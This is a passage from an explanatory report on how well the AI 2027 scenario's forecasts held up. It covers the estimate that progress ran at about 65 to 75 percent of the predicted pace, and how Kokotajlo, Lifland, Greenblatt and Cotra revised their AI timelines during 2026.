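| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| AI's speed-up of software research | Faster | Behind the predicted pace |

Overall, they found that the world had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, an estimate they raised to about 75 percent in July 2026. At 65 percent, the year of explosive progress that the scenario placed in 2027 would instead run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. This is a respectable result for such a bold scenario, but 2025 tested only the opening chapters, which described better assistants and richer companies. It gives little evidence about whether the later chapters are right.

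The group then changed its forecasts repeatedly. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers had slipped to late 2029. In April he moved it to the middle of 2028, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, partly because he had reduced the length of task such a system would have to manage from three years to one. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts slightly in August. When Lifland graded the scenario in February, he expected AI to automate coding only in the early 2030s. Nine months later he forecast a more capable system for 2027.

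Other specialists also underestimated AI progress in 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the July investigators, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months* reports that Cotra revised a forecast of software agents a month after making it because they were improving faster than she had predicted.

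A forecast that moves by several years in nine months can't be accurate to within a year, even if its latest version is the best available. Both 2028 and the early 2030s remain reasonable guesses for when superhuman AI will arrive. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz says he thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it stakes everything on 2027 and has no fallback if nothing happens.
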